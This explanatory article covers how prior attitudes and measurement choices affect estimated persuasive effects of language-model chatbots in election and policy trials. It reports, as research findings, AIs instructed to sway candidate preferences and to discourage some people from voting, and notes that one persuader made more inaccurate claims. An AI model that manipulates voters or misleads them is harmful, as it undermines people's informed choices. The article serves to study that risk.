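# How prior attitudes, partisanship and trust in AI change the measured persuasive effect of language models

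## What a persuasion experiment measures and where prior attitudes enter

Research on AI persuasion studies how far large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe, prefer or do. Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments in which people talk with a model or read something it wrote, then report their opinions on a numerical scale. Researchers then report how far the AI moved opinions on average, for example in points out of 100. But participants already have opinions, which may be long settled on a subject such as a presidential election. A sceptic's claim that these prior attitudes swamp the effect of the AI can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the experiments work.

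### A trial from start to finish

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran a trial before the 2024 US presidential election that follows the standard pattern. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong preference for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong preference for Donald Trump). This number measures their prior attitude, which is what they believed or preferred before talking to the AI. They also rated how likely they were to vote and how much they trusted AI systems such as ChatGPT, and wrote a few sentences about the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in choosing a president.

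The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader arguing for either Harris or Trump. They instructed the model to hold a persuasive, respectful and fact-based conversation, and gave it the participant's preference score, likelihood of voting and chosen topic so that it could tailor its case. After three rounds of messages, participants answered the candidate question again. Of the 2,457 people who completed the opening questions, 2,306 finished the study.

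Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything that came before the conversation, including their prior attitudes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 1,500 participants in three groups, the average prior attitudes were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average, was about 25 or 26 points in every group. Researchers also use the SD as a common unit for comparing results on different scales. If answers have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD.

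Trials measure persuasive effects against different comparison conditions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants in the comparison condition chatted with the model about travel. In a second trial by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the comparison model argued that cats are better than dogs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI persuaders with human ones, after participants had rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The US election trial had no neutral conversation in its main comparison. Its headline effect is the difference between people who talked with the pro-Trump AI and people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, so it combines persuasion in both directions.

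In a pre-post design, participants answer the same question before and after treatment (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*). Some researchers avoid this design because people who remember their first answer may feel pressure to repeat it. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by running six established experiments on 13,163 people, with and without the question beforehand. Asking it beforehand slightly reduced the measured effects, but it made the estimates so much more precise that they still recommend it in most cases. AI effects measured this way may therefore be a little too small.

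### Average effects and effects within groups

Each participant could give two answers, one after meeting persuader A and one after meeting persuader B, but nobody can observe both for the same person. The average treatment effect is the mean of all participants' A answers minus the mean of all their B answers, as Winston Lin (2013) defines it in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*. Because the experiment assigns persuaders at random, the difference between the two groups' observed averages is a sound estimate of this effect.

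An average effect can hide large differences between participants. A trial would find an average effect of 3 points if everyone moved by 3 points, but also if half the participants moved by 6 and the rest did not move. A conditional average treatment effect is the same difference in means within one group, such as people who began as strong opponents of a policy. If the effect differs between groups, the characteristic that defines them is a moderator. The textbook chapter *Moderators and mediators of intervention effects* gives the example of eligibility for free school meals, which is a moderator if an intervention has a different effect on eligible and ineligible children. Prior attitude may also be a moderator, but it is measured on a scale rather than as two categories.

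Researchers usually test for moderation with a regression, an equation fitted to everyone's answers at once:

final attitude = α + β × treatment + γ × prior attitude + δ × (treatment × prior attitude) + error

Treatment is 1 for people who met persuader A and 0 for people who met persuader B. Prior attitude is measured in standard deviations from the average, so an average participant scores 0 and someone one standard deviation above average scores +1.

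- α is the expected final attitude of a person with an average prior who met persuader B.
- β is the effect of meeting persuader A instead, for a person with an average prior.
- γ is the difference in final attitude between two people who both met persuader B and whose priors lie one SD apart.
- δ, the interaction, is the amount by which the treatment effect grows or shrinks for each additional SD of prior attitude.

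The effect on people with a given prior is β plus δ times that prior. If δ is zero, the AI moves people by the same amount wherever they started. Because the prior is measured from its average, β estimates the average treatment effect for the whole sample, as Winston Lin shows. On the raw scale from 0 to 100, β would be the effect on a person who began at exactly 0. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses the same type of test, multiplying treatment by participants' prior support for a petition.

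Researchers randomly assign the persuader but not participants' prior attitudes. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for people who run experiments, therefore treats an interaction between the two as descriptive. The interaction can show that the effect is larger among people with certain priors, but those people may also differ in age, education or interest in politics. It does not establish that changing someone's prior would change the effect. In the election trial, the model also knew each participant's score and was instructed to encourage voting among some participants and discourage it among others. People with different priors therefore received different conversations, so a difference in effect could come from the message as well as from the listener.

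### Four meanings of "swamp"

The claim that prior attitudes swamp the effect of AI persuasion may mean that knowing a participant's first answer helps predict their final answer far more than knowing which AI they encountered. In the regression, this means γ is large and β is small.

The claim may instead be about moderation, meaning that the AI moves people with some priors more than others, or even moves some of them away from the position it argues for. This is a claim about δ, and it is the only one of the four in which the effect itself depends on the prior.

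Another possibility is that participants have reached the top of the scale. Someone who already answers 100 cannot give a higher answer, even if the conversation strengthened their opinion. Among Trump supporters in the election trial, the median stated likelihood of voting was already 100 per cent before the conversation. Scale limits can produce an interaction in the regression even when the underlying change was the same for everyone.

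Finally, the claim may be about exposure. A trial puts a persuader in front of every participant. Outside a trial, exposure is often voluntary, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and people's existing views may influence whether they talk politics with a chatbot. Even assignment by researchers does not guarantee exposure. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), assignment raised the share of people who ever saw the intended argument by only 51 percentage points.

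### The election trial in numbers

The main regression from the US election trial contains both γ and δ, so it shows both prediction and moderation in the same data. The outcome is final candidate preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and treatment is 1 for the pro-Trump AI and 0 for the pro-Harris AI. Lin and colleagues also included a term for whether the conversation was about policy or personality, which does not change how the other terms are interpreted.

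One SD of prior preference goes with 40.9 points of final preference. Meeting the pro-Trump AI instead of the pro-Harris AI goes with 2.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.7. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. The interaction is 0.8 points per SD, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.5. Putting the coefficients together gives the expected final answers of three kinds of participant:

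| Prior preference | After pro-Harris AI | After pro-Trump AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SD below the average (toward Harris) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Average | 42.7 | 45.5 | 2.9 |
| One SD above the average (toward Trump) | 83.6 | 87.3 | 3.7 |

The answers climb by more than 80 points down a column but change by only 2 to 4 points across a row, so "swamp" is a fair word if the claim is about prediction. The regression's R-squared, the share of the variation in final answers that it accounts for, is 0.94, and nearly all of that comes from the prior. The choice of AI persuader accounts for about a thousandth of the variation, by a rough calculation from the coefficients.

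The case for moderation is much weaker. The effect is 3.7 points for people who leaned toward Trump and 2.1 points for people who leaned toward Harris. The first is about 1.7 times the second, but the difference is only 1.5 points between people who began most of the scale apart. The confidence interval only just excludes zero. At its lower end, the effect would be practically the same for everyone, and at its upper end, it would range from about 1.4 to 4.4 points. The effect has the same direction in all of these cases. Scale limits may also account for part of the gap, since Harris supporters in the table finish so close to 0 that the pro-Harris AI had almost no room to move them further.

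### Why a dominant prior and a nearly uniform effect can coexist

The two findings are compatible because R-squared depends heavily on how much participants differed to begin with and does not measure the treatment's effect. The trial's check on its random assignment implies that prior preferences had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 is 50, when half the sample answers 0 and half answers 100, so most participants must have answered near one end of the scale or the other. With people that far apart, the first answer is bound to predict the last one well. If the researchers had recruited only undecided voters, R-squared would have fallen sharply, even if the AI had moved each of those voters by the same 2.9 points.

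The coefficients of 41 and 2.9 also measure different things. The larger one is a difference between people, which reflects a lifetime of influence from family, party and news, while the smaller one is the causal effect of three rounds of messages. A short chat is unlikely to do as much as all those influences combined, so the gap between the coefficients is not evidence that the chat had no effect.

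*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) illustrates this pattern with two parallel lines on a graph, one for each of two political groups. A line's height shows how much the group supports a policy, and its slope shows the effect of an argument. The slopes are similar, so both groups move in the same direction and remain about as far apart as before. The book's opening example is an experiment in which some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Participants rated their support for the tax from 1 to 7. In a sample recruited through an online labour market, Republicans who didn't read the article were more than a point more favourable than Democrats who didn't. The article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a separate sample of policy professionals, where the parties began about 2.5 points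 apart, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

Coppock counts these results as parallel because everyone moved toward the article's position. The word fits the online sample only loosely, since the effect on Republicans was twice that on Democrats. Judging by the standard errors, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, while the difference among the professionals is well within the range of chance. Coppock acknowledges that effects are not identical across groups. The example supports the more modest claim that opponents of a policy can move toward an argument for it while continuing to disagree with it.

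A strong prior can even make a small effect easier to detect. In the election trial, the two groups' starting preferences differed by chance by about 2 points, nearly as much as the 2.9-point effect. Comparing only final answers would have given a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, too wide to detect that effect. Adjusting for each person's first answer cut the margin to about 0.9 points. Without the first answers, the same precision would have required roughly sixteen times as many participants.

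The interaction in this trial cannot detect one form of moderation, however. Suppose that arguments work only against the position a participant already holds, and that they move people by 3 points. A Harris supporter then moves 3 points toward Trump after talking to the pro-Trump AI and doesn't move after talking to the pro-Harris AI. A Trump supporter moves 3 points toward Harris after talking to the pro-Harris AI and doesn't move after talking to the pro-Trump AI. Both groups show a 3-point gap between the two AIs, so the interaction is zero, even though each AI persuaded only the participants it argued against. Vargiu and Nai report a similar pattern, in which the chatbots had more success with a candidate's initial opponents than with existing supporters. To measure this difference, researchers have to analyze supporters and opponents separately and compare each persuader with a neutral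 conversation or with the participants' own first answers.

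## Why the same argument moves people by different amounts

Psychologists and political scientists studied how prior attitudes affect persuasion long before chatbots existed. Their theories predict different values of δ, the interaction in the regression above. Some imply that an argument moves everyone by about the same amount, others that it moves opponents less or even pushes them further from its position. Most of the experiments that test these theories used human-written articles, videos and advertisements. The experiments also show that the choice of measurement scale can create or hide a difference between groups.

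### Motivated reasoning and backlash

According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people want to be accurate but also want to reach conclusions that suit them. As Coppock describes the theory, when the second goal dominates, people interpret new information as support for their own side whatever it shows. The most pessimistic prediction is backlash, in which an argument against someone's position makes them hold it more strongly. The treatment effect would then be positive for people with some prior attitudes and negative for people with others.

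In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students who supported or opposed capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting the opposite. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. On average, supporters then reported becoming more supportive of capital punishment and opponents more opposed, although both had read the same mixed evidence.

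Edwards and Smith's *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) found a possible mechanism in two further experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the theory into political science in 2006, arguing that this bias, together with a preference for information people already agree with, pushes their views further apart.

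These studies give good evidence that people dislike opposing arguments, but weaker evidence that those arguments backfire. Lord and colleagues gave everyone mixed evidence, so they had no comparison group, and they relied on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. Taber and Lodge let participants choose which arguments to read. Most chose arguments from their own side, so the two sides may have moved apart because those arguments persuaded them.

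Later work on mixed evidence also found less polarisation than the original result suggests. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find polarisation in people's reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed, and it was generally stronger among people with extreme attitudes. But Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who began neutral and became moderate. They found that moves from moderate to extreme occurred, but infrequently.

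### Randomised tests for backlash

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) looked for backlash in three experiments. They recorded attitudes in an earlier survey, randomly assigned people to different information, and estimated the effects separately for supporters and opponents of a policy.

The first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans and began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented study that linked strict gun laws to either fewer or more gun deaths and assaults. An index of views on specific policies barely moved in either group. But the evidence against gun laws reduced the share who wanted stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among supporters and 3 points among opponents. Only the change among supporters was clearly larger than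 chance would produce, so the people who moved most were those whose position the evidence challenged.

In the capital punishment experiment, Guess and Coppock reused the materials of Lord and colleagues but added conditions in which both studies reached the same conclusion. Replacing two studies against the death penalty with two in favour raised support by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale among existing supporters and by 0.23 among opponents, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Belief that the death penalty deters crime rose by about one point in both groups. Prior attitude therefore affected how much the studies changed support for the death penalty, but not how much they changed the factual belief that it deters crime.

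The difference in support came mainly from evidence against the death penalty. Each study presenting such evidence lowered support by 0.33 points among supporters and only 0.04 among opponents. A tendency to resist unwelcome evidence would produce the opposite pattern. But opponents averaged about 1.8 on the 1-to-7 scale after reading one study of each kind, so they had little room to become more opposed.

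Across all three experiments, including one on the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information. The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) also reports tests for backlash by party, ideology, strength of attitude and importance of the issue, which found one possible case. On one measure, evidence against gun control made people who considered the issue unimportant more favourable to gun control. The effect was weak and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It was also unexpected in this group, because most theories predict backlash among people who care a great deal about an issue.

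These averages don't rule out backlash among some people. If four people in five move 5 points toward an argument and the fifth moves 5 points away, the group still moves 3 points toward it on average. Guess and Coppock therefore checked whether answers became more spread out, as they would if some people moved each way. They found no wider spread for gun control or capital punishment. Some comparisons in the minimum wage experiment showed a wider spread, but this could also happen if everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts.

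The absence of backlash does not refute motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little argued that motivated reasoning would often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. If he is right, researchers should look for smaller effects among opponents as well as reversed ones.

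### Who receives a message and who accepts it

The political scientist John Zaller proposed a different explanation in 1992. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, as Guess and Coppock summarise it, a message must reach people before they can accept or reject it. People who pay little attention to politics seldom encounter political messages, while those who pay close attention encounter many but know enough to resist the ones that conflict with their views. The people in between are the most likely to change their minds.

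The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting if received | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 95% | 10% | 10% |

In an experiment, nearly everyone receives the message, so persuasion depends only on the chance of accepting it. The least aware people would then appear the easiest to persuade, although outside the experiment they change their minds less often than moderately aware people. A trial can therefore measure each group's response correctly and still mislead readers about which group would change most in ordinary life.

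In the last part of the model, people answer survey questions using whatever considerations come to mind. An argument may add a new consideration, but it may also remind well-informed people of counterarguments they already know. The model therefore allows for some backlash, especially among those who know the most.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock's alternative to these theories is the parallel pattern described above. The strong form of this hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock accepts that this is easy to disprove, because a large enough experiment will nearly always detect some difference. The weak form, which the experiments by Guess and Coppock support, is that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions.

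The largest test of whether persuasion depends on the audience used campaign advertisements. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch either recent campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote.

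On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect on ratings was 0.035 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the standard error was just as large, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

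The researchers found a clearer difference when they compared each viewer's party with the side the advertisement supported. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats' ratings by 0.11 points, while pro-Republican ones moved them by 0.03 points in the opposite direction to the one intended, a shift that could be due to chance. Republicans' ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.05 points after either kind.

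Coppock and colleagues estimate how much the true effects of advertisements on candidate ratings vary across advertisements and across viewers grouped by party and type of state. The standard deviation is 0.15 points on a 5-point scale. This is small in absolute terms, which supports their conclusion that there are no large differences between groups behind the small averages, but it is three times the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, more than a third of them would move ratings in the opposite direction from the one intended.

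A formal test rejected the hypothesis that all these effects on ratings were identical. The p-value, which is the probability of finding at least as much variation if the effects were identical, was 0.0002. For voting intention, it was 0.096 (misprinted as 0.96 and corrected in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*), which is not strong evidence of either variation or uniformity.

In the discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. When an argument for a policy moves two groups by different amounts, they grow further apart if the group that already favours the policy moves more, and converge if the other group does.

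Sides also questioned how far the theory applies to real politics, because Coppock sets aside group cues, which are messages about which groups support a position. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. An AI that argues for a presidential candidate also supplies a party cue, so Coppock's findings on policy arguments may not apply.

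### The same evidence on different scales

Bayesian updating is a mathematical model of how people might revise a belief when they receive evidence. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 80 per cent corresponds to odds of 4, because 80 divided by 20 is 4. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

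The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose four people believe a false claim with different degrees of confidence, and all see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is one third for all four people.

| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
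|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.33 | 25% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.33 | 57% | 23 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.33 | 86% | 9 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 99 | 33 | 97% | 2 | 1.10 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the same evidence lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. In percentage points, however, someone who began at 50 per cent moves about thirteen times as far as someone who began at 99. A researcher who analyses percentage points will therefore find strong moderation by prior belief, even though everyone gave the evidence the same weight. Analysing log-odds instead would show no moderation.

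Conversely, suppose that everyone's belief in a claim falls by 5 percentage points. For someone who starts at 50 per cent, that requires evidence 1.2 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The ratio is 2.1 for someone who starts at 95 per cent and 6.3 for someone who starts at 99 per cent. An equal drop in points would therefore mean that the most confident people responded most strongly to the evidence.

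People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks a source would make the same argument whether or not the claim were true has no reason to change their mind, since the ratio is then 1. Someone who thinks the source usually misleads might even become less convinced of the claim. The Bayesian model is therefore compatible with many patterns, including backlash, as Guess and Coppock note. Researchers have to assume something about how people judge the evidence to get a testable prediction from the model.

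How far people move also depends on how certain they are, even when they start from the same estimate. Suppose that two people both estimate that a policy would help 70 per cent of families, but one is fairly sure, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other is unsure, with a standard deviation of 20. They then see evidence that points to 40 per cent, also with a standard deviation of 20. In a common version of the Bayesian model, each person averages the old estimate and the new one, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The sure person moves to 68 per cent and the unsure person to 55. Researchers cannot explain this difference if they record only the first estimate.

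The model fits beliefs about facts better than it fits support for policies, which cannot be true or false in the same way. As Little put it in the discussion of Coppock's book, it is not obvious how to apply Bayes' rule to an attitude. But the choice of scale also affects policy experiments. In the minimum wage experiment by Guess and Coppock, 1,169 people each watched two videos, then rated their support for a higher federal minimum wage from 1 to 7 and named their preferred amount in dollars. The table compares people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one on each side.

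| Videos and measure | Effect on opponents of a raise | Effect on supporters of a raise |
|---|---|---|
| Two in favour, support from 1 to 7 | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| Two in favour, preferred wage | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| Two against, support from 1 to 7 | −0.13 | −0.48 |
| Two against, preferred wage | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |

The videos in favour of a raise moved opponents about twice as far as supporters on the 7-point scale, but less than half as far in dollars. Judging by the standard errors, neither gap is quite large enough to rule out chance. Part of the reversal probably comes from the limit of the 7-point scale, because supporters averaged 6.3 even after one video on each side. Supporters had more room to move in dollars, but they also started from a higher wage. As a share of each group's typical answer, the increases were closer, at roughly 9 per cent for opponents and 12 per cent for supporters.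 The videos against a raise moved supporters further on both measures, so not every difference between the groups depends on the measure used.

### Ceiling effects

Researchers call the scale limit described above a ceiling effect. Suppose an argument strengthens everyone's support for a policy by 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who began at 70 now answers 76, but someone who began at 97 can only go up to 100, and someone who began at 100 stays there. The recorded changes are 6, 3 and 0, although the argument had the same effect on all three people.

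In the US election trial by Lin and colleagues, the effect on stated likelihood of voting was larger among people who began below 100 per cent than among those already at 100. Among Harris supporters, talking to the pro-Harris AI instead of the pro-Trump AI raised it by 2.1 percentage points on average, by 5.2 points for those who began below 100 and by 0.5 for those already there. Among Trump supporters, talking to the pro-Trump AI instead of the pro-Harris AI raised it by 4.0 points for those who began below 100 and by 0.8 for those already there.

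Lin and colleagues chose to split the sample at 100 per cent only after seeing the data. Their planned test, which used the whole range of starting points, gave weaker evidence. The interaction was significant among Trump supporters but not among Harris supporters (p = 0.095).

A ceiling effect is a plausible explanation because the AIs mostly worked by raising turnout intentions among their own candidate's supporters. They did not significantly change the intentions of the other candidate's supporters. People already at 100 per cent could not go higher, so the small effect among them must mean that their answers fell slightly less after talking to the AI on their own side.

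The average of 2.1 points therefore describes few Harris supporters well. Judging from the figures, only about a third of them began below 100 per cent, and the effect on that third was more than twice the average.

This ceiling may also be partly real, since someone who is certain to vote cannot become more likely to do so. But two people who both choose the highest answer on an attitude scale may differ greatly in how strongly they hold the opinion, so a longer scale or harder questions could reveal a change in attitude that the original scale missed.

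### Regression to the mean

People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as mood or a careless click. An extreme first answer is likely to be partly due to chance, so the same person's next answer will tend to be closer to the average. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make an ineffective message look persuasive.

Suppose answers average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a fifth of the variation between people is temporary. On average, a person's second answer then keeps four fifths of the first answer's distance from 50. Now suppose an argument for a policy raises everyone's support by 3 points.

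| First answer | Expected second answer without the argument | Expected second answer with the argument | Change from first answer | Difference from comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 21 | +11 | +3 |
| 50 | 50 | 53 | +3 | +3 |
| 90 | 82 | 85 | −5 | +3 |

The argument had the same effect on everyone, but changes from the first answer alone would suggest that it worked very well on opponents and backfired among supporters. People in the comparison group drift toward the average by the same amount, so comparing the two groups separates the argument's effect from this drift. Trials on conspiracy beliefs include a comparison group for the same reason.

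Regression to the mean may explain a pattern in Lin and colleagues' Canadian trial, held before the 2025 federal election. Stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points among supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney who started below 100 per cent and then talked with a pro-Carney AI. It fell by 1.2 points among those who started at 100 per cent. Regression to the mean would produce both changes, but a ceiling at 100 per cent could not cause the fall.

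The randomised comparison also suggests that the AI had little effect. Under the standard instructions, Carney supporters who talked with the pro-Carney AI ended only 0.5 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the AI for his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre (confidence interval −1.8 to 2.7). This average could still hide an effect on people whose initial likelihood of voting was below 100 per cent, but testing for one would require a randomised comparison within that group.

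### Turning a scale into yes or no

Researchers often reduce a scale to two categories, such as support and opposition, or ask a yes-or-no question from the start. Such a measure registers only the people who cross the dividing line. Suppose that an argument moves everyone 4 points toward a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and that researchers count an answer of 50 or more as support. Each of three groups has answers spread evenly over a 20-point range:

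| Group | Answers before | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 10 to 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Undecided | 40 to 60 | 50% | 70% |
| Supporters | 70 to 90 | 100% | 100% |

Everyone moves by the same 4 points, but support rises by 20 percentage points among undecided people and not at all in the other groups, so only undecided people appear open to persuasion. An argument that moved a firm opponent from 10 to 45 would also leave measured support unchanged, because that person still wouldn't count as a supporter.

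A yes-or-no outcome can also hide differences in how an AI affects supporters and opponents. In the US election trial, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking with the pro-Harris AI. The increase was nearly the same among Harris and Trump supporters, with a difference of 0.2 points and a confidence interval from −2.0 to 1.7. The AI changed candidate preferences mostly among opponents but raised the likelihood of voting mostly among supporters, and Lin and colleagues suggest that these two patterns cancelled out. An opponent who switches sides and a supporter who decides to vote each add one vote to Harris's total. Although vote choice is a good measure for predicting an election result, it is therefore a poor way to find out how an AI affected different kinds of voter.

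## Experiments on candidates and policies, by party and prior position

Several trials of AI persuasion recorded participants' party or prior position before treatment, so researchers could check whether either changed the effect. In some trials, researchers randomly assigned participants to receive arguments for one side or the other. In others, everyone received arguments for the same side, or the AI always argued against the participant's own position. How to interpret a difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans depends on which of these designs a trial used.

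### Three national elections

Lin and colleagues followed their US trial with similar ones before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The Canadian AIs argued for Carney or Poilievre, and the Polish ones for the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. Participants again rated their preference from 0 to 100, with the more right-leaning candidate at 100.

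Among people with an average prior preference, final answers after the two opposing AIs differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada (confidence interval 7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). This gap grew with prior preference for the right-leaning candidate, by 0.8 points per standard deviation in the United States, 1.1 in Canada and 2.1 in Poland. The effect had the same direction for people one standard deviation above and below the average.

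Only the American interaction was statistically significant, but this does not show that priors matter only in the United States. As a share of the average effect, the interaction was 27 per cent per SD in the United States, 11 per cent in Canada and 21 per cent in Poland. The Canadian interval runs from −15 to 37 per cent and the Polish one from −13 to 56 per cent, so both include the American figure. The estimates are imprecise partly because they cover only people who talked with an AI under the standard instructions, about half of the Canadian sample.

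The limits of the scale may have narrowed the gap on the left in Canada and Poland, as in the United States. According to the regressions, people one standard deviation to the left of average finished at about 2 in Canada and 6 in Poland after talking with the left-leaning candidate's AI. People one standard deviation to the right finished at about 78 and 82 after talking with the right-leaning candidate's AI.

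The content of the conversation made a larger difference than these interactions. In the US trial, the gap between the AIs was about 3.8 points when they discussed policy and 1.9 when they discussed the candidates' personal qualities. When the researchers told the AIs to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

In their replies to referees, which Nature published with the referees' reports on the manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues argue that these results contradict theories of politically motivated reasoning, which predict that people will disregard facts that challenge their side. One referee objected that the "no facts" instructions also forbade rationality and critical thinking, so the missing facts may not account for the whole drop. The results are also compatible with the weaker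 version of the theory that Little described, in which people give less weight to unwelcome facts but don't ignore them.

In Poland, the moderation by prior preference may come partly from differences in what the AI said to different people, and not only from how those people responded. Under the standard instructions, the AI tailored its case to the participant, and the gap between the AIs grew by 2.1 points for each SD of prior preference toward Nawrocki. Under instructions that greatly reduced tailoring, the gap shrank by 2.5 points per SD, while the average effect barely changed. The difference between the two patterns was only just significant (p = 0.046) and was one of many tested, so it may be due to chance.

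It is unclear why the American effect was so much smaller. Lin and colleagues suggest that voters had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made less difference. This fits the Bayesian model described above, in which people who are already sure of an estimate move less. But the three elections also differed in their parties and candidates, and general familiarity with Trump doesn't show how certain each participant was.

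### Movement among supporters and opponents

The gap between two opposing AIs is the sum of a group's shift after talking to the other side's AI and its shift after talking to its own side's AI, so the gap alone doesn't show which shift was larger. Reports on the US trial give the first shift for each group. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and 404 Media reports that the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Subtracting these figures from the gaps in the regression gives a rough estimate of the second shift. The regression gaps are for people one SD from the average, which is close to where most supporters stood.

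| Participants | Gap between the two AIs | Shift after the opposing AI | Remainder for the AI on their side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely Trump voters | 3.7 | 3.9 | about 0 |
| Likely Harris voters | 2.1 | 1.5 | about 0.6 |

In these figures, most of the movement was among opponents. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* likewise reports that participants' preferences strengthened only slightly after they talked with a chatbot on their own side. If so, each AI's effect depended heavily on prior preference, which is not apparent from the small interaction in the regression.

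However, the apparent asymmetry may be partly an artefact of regression to the mean. The trial had no neutral conversation, so researchers can estimate these separate shifts only by comparing participants' answers before and after the conversation, and those changes include any drift that would have happened without persuasion. Suppose that each AI moves everyone by 2 points, and that Trump supporters' answers would drift 1 point toward the middle anyway. Trump supporters would then move 3 points toward Harris after talking to the pro-Harris AI but only 1 point toward Trump after talking to the pro-Trump AI, so the opposing AI would look three times as persuasive even though both had the same effect. The 4-point gap between the two groups would still be correct, because the drift is the same in both and cancels out.

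In the actual trial, a drift of about 2 points among Trump supporters would produce the whole asymmetry in their row of the table. Drift of this kind seems to occur in these data. Stated likelihood of voting fell among Polish participants who started at 100 per cent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean.

A ceiling effect would also make the AI on a participant's own side look less persuasive. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, suggested excluding people who already gave their candidate the highest rating and then talked to the AI supporting that candidate. They also pointed out that a single scale from one candidate to the other is ambiguous. Someone who moves from 90 to 86 may have come to like Trump less or Harris more, and an answer of 50 may mean equal liking, equal dislike or indifference.

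The pro-Harris AI moved Trump supporters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters, and the reason is also unclear. Trump supporters may have been more open to persuasion, or the case for Harris may have been stronger. Vargiu and Nai note that the pro-Trump AI also made more inaccurate claims. Comparing opponents alone cannot separate these explanations, because every Trump supporter who talked to an opposing AI talked to the pro-Harris one.

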